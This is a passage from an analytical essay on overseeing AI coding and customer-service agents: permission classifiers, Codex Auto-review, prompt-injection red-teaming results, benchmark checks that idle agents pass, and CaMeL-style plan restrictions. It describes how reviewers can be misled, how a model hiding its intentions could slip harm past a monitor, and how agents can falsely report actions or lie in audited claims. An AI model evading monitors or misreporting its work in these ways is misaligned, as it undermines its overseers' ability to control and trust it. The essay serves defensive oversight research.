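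Tool outputs didn't help until the models knew the rule. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague isn't enough to judge a cancellation if the user might be allowed to cancel colleagues' jobs. For job cancellations, the rule didn't help without the outputs either, because the models couldn't tell whose job it was from the identifier alone. They approved 55% of the out-of-scope cancellations with the original request, 60% with the rule, and 4% with both the rule and the outputs.

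This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that extra material made its classifier worse. Yang and colleagues added the tool outputs but not the agent's explanations, cut each output to 2,000 characters, and planted no hostile text in them. So their figures measure the benefit of showing tool outputs when nobody is attacking.

### Work handed to a sub-agent

An agent can pass part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own conversation with the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message. Suppose the user writes "clean up my branches" and the main agent tells a sub-agent to delete 14 named branches from the team's server. A classifier that watches only the sub-agent sees a precise instruction and an action that follows it exactly, just as it would if the user had written the instruction herself.

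Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands the task to the sub-agent. The user's words are still visible at that point, so the classifier can recognize the 14 deletions as the agent's choice. It then checks the sub-agent's actions as usual. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. The actions have already happened by then, so an objection only adds a warning to the sub-agent's report.

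### Auto mode compared with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions in a prepared environment. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

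| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's approval to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers had the dangerous command on their screens, so they failed through inattention, not because they lacked information. People seem more attentive to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes.

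The study favors auto mode in several ways. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in most of the classifier's known misses, the danger was recognizable but it was doubtful whether the user had consented. The testers had no code of their own to lose, although knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

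Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The same announcement promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

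### Facts added for the classifier

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through if the agent lacked context about the user's environment. The classifier can lack that context too, and some commands don't contain the facts that decide whether they are acceptable. For example, `git push` uploads code, which may be routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. Similarly, `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes, which does no harm if there aren't any.

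Anthropic has since given the classifier information on whether a push is going somewhere public, private or trusted, and whether the project contains uncommitted work. It has also added rules about which kinds of data may go where. Claude Code checks for uncommitted work itself just before a destructive command and passes the result to the classifier, so the agent can't misreport it. A short status also leaves an attacker much less room than a full web page. Designers can therefore give the classifier selected facts without showing it all the tool outputs.

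Whether a repository is public can still be unclear to the classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless its host and name, or something else the classifier can read, indicate otherwise. If the agent runs a command to find out, the result is a tool output and may never reach the classifier. The user can state in a message whether the repository is public, and she or her company can also list trusted repositories, storage and websites in ordinary prose.

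Sometimes the agent can put the missing fact into the command. The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder the variable VAR stands for. If the classifier can't see where the agent set the variable, it blocks the command. The agent can then resubmit the command with the folder's path written out. The classifier doesn't have to trust the agent about the path, because the computer will delete only the folder named in the command.

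Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving the classifier more context. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, where the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. But Anthropic made several changes together, so the effect of each is unknown, and a miss rate on deliberate attacks is weak evidence about everyday use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes choosing what to show a monitor as a trade-off, because showing it more also increases costs, delays and the risk from planted text.

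### What Codex shows its reviewer

OpenAI made a different tradeoff for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can edit project files and run local commands but can't freely use the network or change files in other folders. When it needs to go beyond these limits, a separate reviewing agent can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what this reviewer sees.

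| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's commands | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Agent's explanations | No | Updates shown to the user |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool outputs | No, apart from selected facts | Relevant ones |
| Reviewer's own investigation | None | Read-only checks, which it rarely makes |
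| Actions that skip review | Reading, and edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |

The Codex reviewer could check the cluster's list to see who owns job abc123. But it also reads text that an attacker may have planted, as well as the agent's updates on its own work.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's auto mode denied 83% of real ones, but the two rates are hard to compare because the companies used different actions and Anthropic had only 52. Trębacz and colleagues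 report that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is poor evidence for hiding tool outputs from the checker, because nearly all the difference came from the agents. Without either check, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 70%, even though its reviewer can read tool outputs. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

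Seeing the tool outputs didn't help Codex's reviewer with unstated rules. Its miss rate in Yang and colleagues' test was 93%. Some of the errors that remained once the rules were stated had another cause. The reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

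In one run with the rules stated, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. For 15 of the 16, its written reasons included the action being small, limited or reversible. The reviewer had already given these actions a low rating for authorization, so more context would probably not have changed its verdicts. OpenAI could prevent such approvals by changing the policy so that low risk can't make up for missing permission.

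## Redesigning an agent's task so that less context is needed

Claude Code's classifier has to judge whatever task the user sets, but the owner of a refund agent can change the task. With only the amount and the receipt to go on, even the best overseer made 13 errors in 100 refund claims, paying for 3 dropped kettles and refusing 10 good claims that had no receipt. The table shows the same 100 claims under a series of changes to the task, each added to the ones above it. The scan figures are the ones used earlier, and the rest are illustrative assumptions.

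| Change | What the overseer can now tell apart | Wrongly paid | Wrongly refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Receipt or no receipt | 3 | 10 | |
| Warehouse scan | Item returned or not | 5 | 1 | One scan per return |
| Form filled in by the customer | Arrived damaged or dropped, if the customer admits it | 3 | 1 | Two questions per customer |
| Rule fixed in advance | Nothing new | 3 | 1 | No allowance for unusual cases |
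| Evidence named in each refund | New return or one already refunded | 2 | 1 | One lookup per refund |
| Payments without a receipt held for a week | Right or wrong item in the box | 1 | 1 | Nine honest customers wait |
| Doubtful cases sent to a person | Parcel lost or never sent | 1 | 0 | Five cases to read |

### Facts the agent can't write

The warehouse scans returns without the agent's involvement, so the agent can't invent a return. An overseer who has the scans pays the 11 claims that have a scan but no receipt, 2 of which are bad.

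A short form can supply the cause of the damage. The customer ticks "arrived damaged" or "damaged later", says whether she has posted the item back, and sends the answers straight to the shop's database, so the agent can't alter them. If two of the three people who dropped their kettles admit it on the form, the overseer refuses those two refunds. But customers can lie, and they have more reason to once they learn that the box they tick decides the refund. If all three lie, the two errors return.

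The benchmark tau-bench, from the company Sierra, also relies on records instead of the agent's account. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The benchmark compares the final database with the one that the intended actions would have produced, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's messages for required text. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database is more trustworthy than the conversation because an agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it. The comparison is sensitive to mistakes. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed a successful run with one database entry corrupted, the score fell from 1 to 0.

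Comparing databases fails when the right action is to change nothing. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, an agent that explains the refusal and an agent that never replies leave the database in the same state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o had completed only about 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

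Later repairs have been partial. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a March 2026 release changed the scoring of 112 retail tasks so that a language model also judges statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks have any such statements. The airline tasks kept their old checks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement also describes corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found 23 airline tasks on which doing nothing earned full marks. The 2025 release had 50 airline tasks.

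Another test used near-misses, which are correct solutions with one required step skipped or one value slightly changed. In 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks, the benchmark rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected about half of the near-misses on those 33 tasks.

If the agent must record every refusal with a reason, a shop can tell whether it refused a request or did nothing. A similar record helped in one of the banking tasks, where Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed only the call that logged the customer's identity check. The agent still asked for her date of birth and address, so the conversation looked fine, and a test written by an ordinary coding agent passed the run. The benchmark failed it because the database had no record of the identity check. Logging the identity check makes it part of the final state, as a log entry does for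 a backup.

### A rule fixed before the work starts

The benchmark can compare databases because someone worked out the intended result of each task in advance. A working shop can't know the right result for each claim in advance, but it can set its rule for accepting claims before any come in. For example, it could pay a claim if the warehouse has scanned the item and the customer reports that it arrived damaged, and refuse it otherwise.

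The new rule reduces the number of situations the overseer needs to tell apart, though it doesn't help her tell any more apart. How persuasive a customer is no longer affects the correct verdict, and the agent can't argue for a different standard after seeing which one a claim would meet. The drawback is that refusing a customer whose parcel the courier lost on the way back is now correct, so the shop could report three errors instead of four without treating anybody differently. The table still counts her refusal as an error, because the original policy was meant to cover her.

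*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on an AI system for long projects, describes a similar arrangement. The system keeps its deliverables and the criteria for judging completion fixed throughout a task. If a user materially changes the goal, this starts a new task with new terms.

A rule written in advance can be faulty. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in tau-bench's airline tasks, and retail tasks that told the agent to use "the credit card" of a customer who had several. Rules can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which an AI writes the check from the task and its starting state, before any attempt. On 33 command-line tasks, its checks rejected a do-nothing attempt 97% of the time, but they accepted the reference solution only 45% of the time. A shop that let an AI write its refund rule this way might refuse many valid claims.

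CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to protect agents from prompt injections, fixes the agent's plan as well as the rule. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a name or an address. A hostile message can change one of these values, but it can't add a step to the program.

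*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the system so that software can check the plan before the agent acts. In one example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team approves. The software maps every order in which the plan's steps could occur and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the violation to the planning model, which can repair the plan.

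A shop could require a scan lookup before any refund. The overseer could enforce this rule without seeing what the agent will later read, because the program alone shows the order of the steps. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes a loop could run any number of times. The overseer can check rules about actual values, such as a refund limit, only when the program runs.

### Refunds that name their evidence

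So far the overseer has checked only that a scan exists. Suppose one of the two bad claims without a receipt relies on a scan for which the shop has already paid a refund. If each refund has to cite a scan number, software can look up the number, find the earlier payment and reject the claim. The agent supplies the number, but the overseer doesn't have to trust it, because the lookup exposes a false one.

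CaMeL attaches this kind of evidence automatically by recording where every value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. CaMeL marks the address as untrusted because an attacker might have written the email it came from. A rule can then allow the reminder if the address is already on a trusted list and require the user's approval if it isn't.

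In the refund task, a careless plan might be:

```
message = read_claim()
card = extract("card to refund", message)
refund(card, 40)
```

CaMeL would record that the card number came from the customer's message. If the shop requires card numbers to come from its own payment records, the program stops at the last line. So without reading the message, the overseer can tell whether a refund is going to the original card or to one named in the message. But the record doesn't show whether a value is true, since a value can be correctly marked "customer's form" even if the customer lied on the form.

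Some claims take too much work to check every time. To confirm that a courier recorded damage, for example, someone might have to phone the courier. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a few typed claims to each action, such as "risk is within the limit", and that the overseer check a random selection.

Suppose a refund comes with C claims, exactly one of them false, and the overseer checks B of them. The first claim she picks is true with probability (C − 1)/C. If it is, the next is true with probability (C − 2)/(C − 1), and so on. The chance that she misses the false claim is therefore

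(C − 1)/C × (C − 2)/(C − 1) × … × (C − B)/(C − B + 1) = (C − B)/C,

because everything else cancels. She catches it with probability B/C. If she audits only a share q of all refunds, the chance is qB/C.

If each refund involves four claims and she audits 30% of refunds, checking one claim in each, she has a 7.5% chance of catching a single false claim, which is little protection against one bad refund. But if a fault makes the agent repeat the false claim in 30 refunds, she has about a 90% chance of catching it at least once.

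Spreading her checks across more refunds can also help. Checking one claim in every refund takes as much work as checking all four in a quarter of refunds, and either way she catches a lone false claim 25% of the time. If two of the four claims are false, she catches the problem 50% of the time by checking one claim in every refund, but still only 25% of the time by fully checking a quarter of refunds. As with Freivalds' check, she has to make her random choice after the agent has submitted its claims.

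Bańka and Chudziak tested the idea with an AI trader that proposed trades to an AI risk manager. When the trader attached typed claims, the manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades, compared with 9% or less when it saw only the trades. This difference overstates the benefit because every borderline trade complied with the rules, so a manager that approved them all would have been right.

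The experiment also provides only weak evidence that audits deter lying. Suppose the trader gains V when a false claim succeeds and loses L when the manager catches it. Ignoring the cost of writing the claims, the trader no longer gains on average from lying once the chance of being caught reaches V/(V + L). With the experiment's usual values of V = 1 and L = 2, that threshold is one third. Auditing 30% of trades gives at most a 30% chance of catching a lie, even if each audit checks every claim. Yet bad trades made up only about 1% of approvals or less, even when the manager never audited anything, so something other than the audits must have kept the trader mostly honest. The experiment also assumed that an audit always gives the right answer, which a phone call to a courier may not.

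### Payments that can still be canceled

A reversible action lets the overseer use evidence that arrives after her first verdict. Suppose the shop marks refunds without a receipt as pending for a week, during which warehouse staff open the boxes. They find an older kettle in one box than the one the customer claimed for, and the shop cancels the payment. Nine honest customers also wait a week for their money. Holding every refund would make 66 honest customers wait without catching any more false claims. The shop would still refund the third dropped kettle, because a cracked kettle can look the same whether the courier or its owner dropped it.

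The delay helps only if the action can be undone and someone reviews it before the week ends. Claude Code's users can reverse its file edits, but an agent can't take back an email or a cash payment, so the overseer needs enough information before the agent takes actions like these.

### Doubtful cases for a person with full access

The fixed rule refuses all 29 claims that have neither a receipt nor a scan. Suppose five of these customers wrote on the form that they had posted the kettle. Their answers conflict with the warehouse's records, so the shop sends these five cases to a person who can read the messages and ask the courier. The courier lost one parcel, and the other four customers never sent anything. Each case takes ten minutes, so the shop spends 50 minutes correcting its last wrong refusal. If the person mistakenly pays one of the other four, the total number of errors is the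 same as before.

The one remaining error is approving the claim of the customer who dropped her kettle and lied on the form. Her claim looks exactly like the 57 valid ones, with a receipt, a scan and the right box ticked. Somebody would have to spend almost ten hours reading all 58 message threads to find it and save $40.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much human work such a filter can save on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. An agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. When software allowed any action that met a rule about trusted data and sent only the rest to a person, the number fell to about 32, without reducing the number of tasks completed. An existing system called FIDES, which also keeps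 untrusted text away from the planning model, needed about 19.

Their own agent knows the rules and plans around them. It completed 59% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for the agent that always asked. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, someone can read it once and then let the agent do all ten. The experiment assumes that people always decide correctly, but real reviewers get tired, which gives a shop another reason to send them five full cases rather than a hundred short requests.

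### What a narrower task can lose

People often use an agent because it can deal with things that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a customer ticks "arrived damaged" on a form and mentions in her message that the kettle gave her an electric shock. She correctly gets $40 under the shop's rule, but the form has no box for the shock. Nobody warns the other buyers, and a count of refund errors wouldn't include the missed warning.

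In experiments, narrowing an agent's task can also reduce how much it gets done. Kolluri and colleagues report that defenses such as CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. This test may understate CaMeL's performance, because the testers were presenting a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL to their setup.

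The loss is larger when an agent has to operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write its complete plan before it saw the screen. The plan had to allow for every window or message that might appear, so it contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran. Even with that many branches, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, though some smaller models improved by up to 19%.

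Part of the loss comes from crude rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two rules on AgentDojo using the same enforcement software. One blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text, and the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The other checked where the values in each action came from, and the agent completed 62.5%. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either rule. For a shop, this favors checking where the card number came from over banning refunds once the agent has read a message.

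Kolluri and colleagues add that the usual comparison is unfair, because the undefended agent acts freely while the defended one has nobody to ask when a rule blocks it. An organization that wouldn't let an undefended agent act without approval should compare how much each agent can do with the same number of approvals. By that measure, the defended agents did better.

Requiring a stricter format for actions seems to hurt agents' performance very little. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, had agents write their actions as programs that a compiler checks for forbidden effects. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher this way on a later version of tau-bench, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them correct mistakes. On a set of programming problems, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. But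 these agents could still read the conversation and change course, so the results are weak evidence about agents that must plan without seeing it.

The most important factor is probably whether the right next step depends on text the planner isn't allowed to read. Kolluri and colleagues also tested their agent on websites where it had to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading what other people had written. It completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent, with no approvals, though planted instructions sometimes distracted the undefended agent. The planner can't handle a request to do whatever an email asks without reading the email, because the email determines the steps.

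The shop can still use much of the agent's judgment if it limits only the agent's power to pay. The agent can still read every message and send any case to a person, but it can't release a payment that the rule forbids. A report of an electric shock would then reach somebody who could act on it. An honest agent might also flag the last dropped kettle, if the customer admitted in her messages what she denied on the form. A dishonest agent could keep quiet, but the shop would then be no worse off than in the last row of the table. Each unnecessary flag would take up about ten minutes of a person's time, so the shop would have to watch how many the agent raises.
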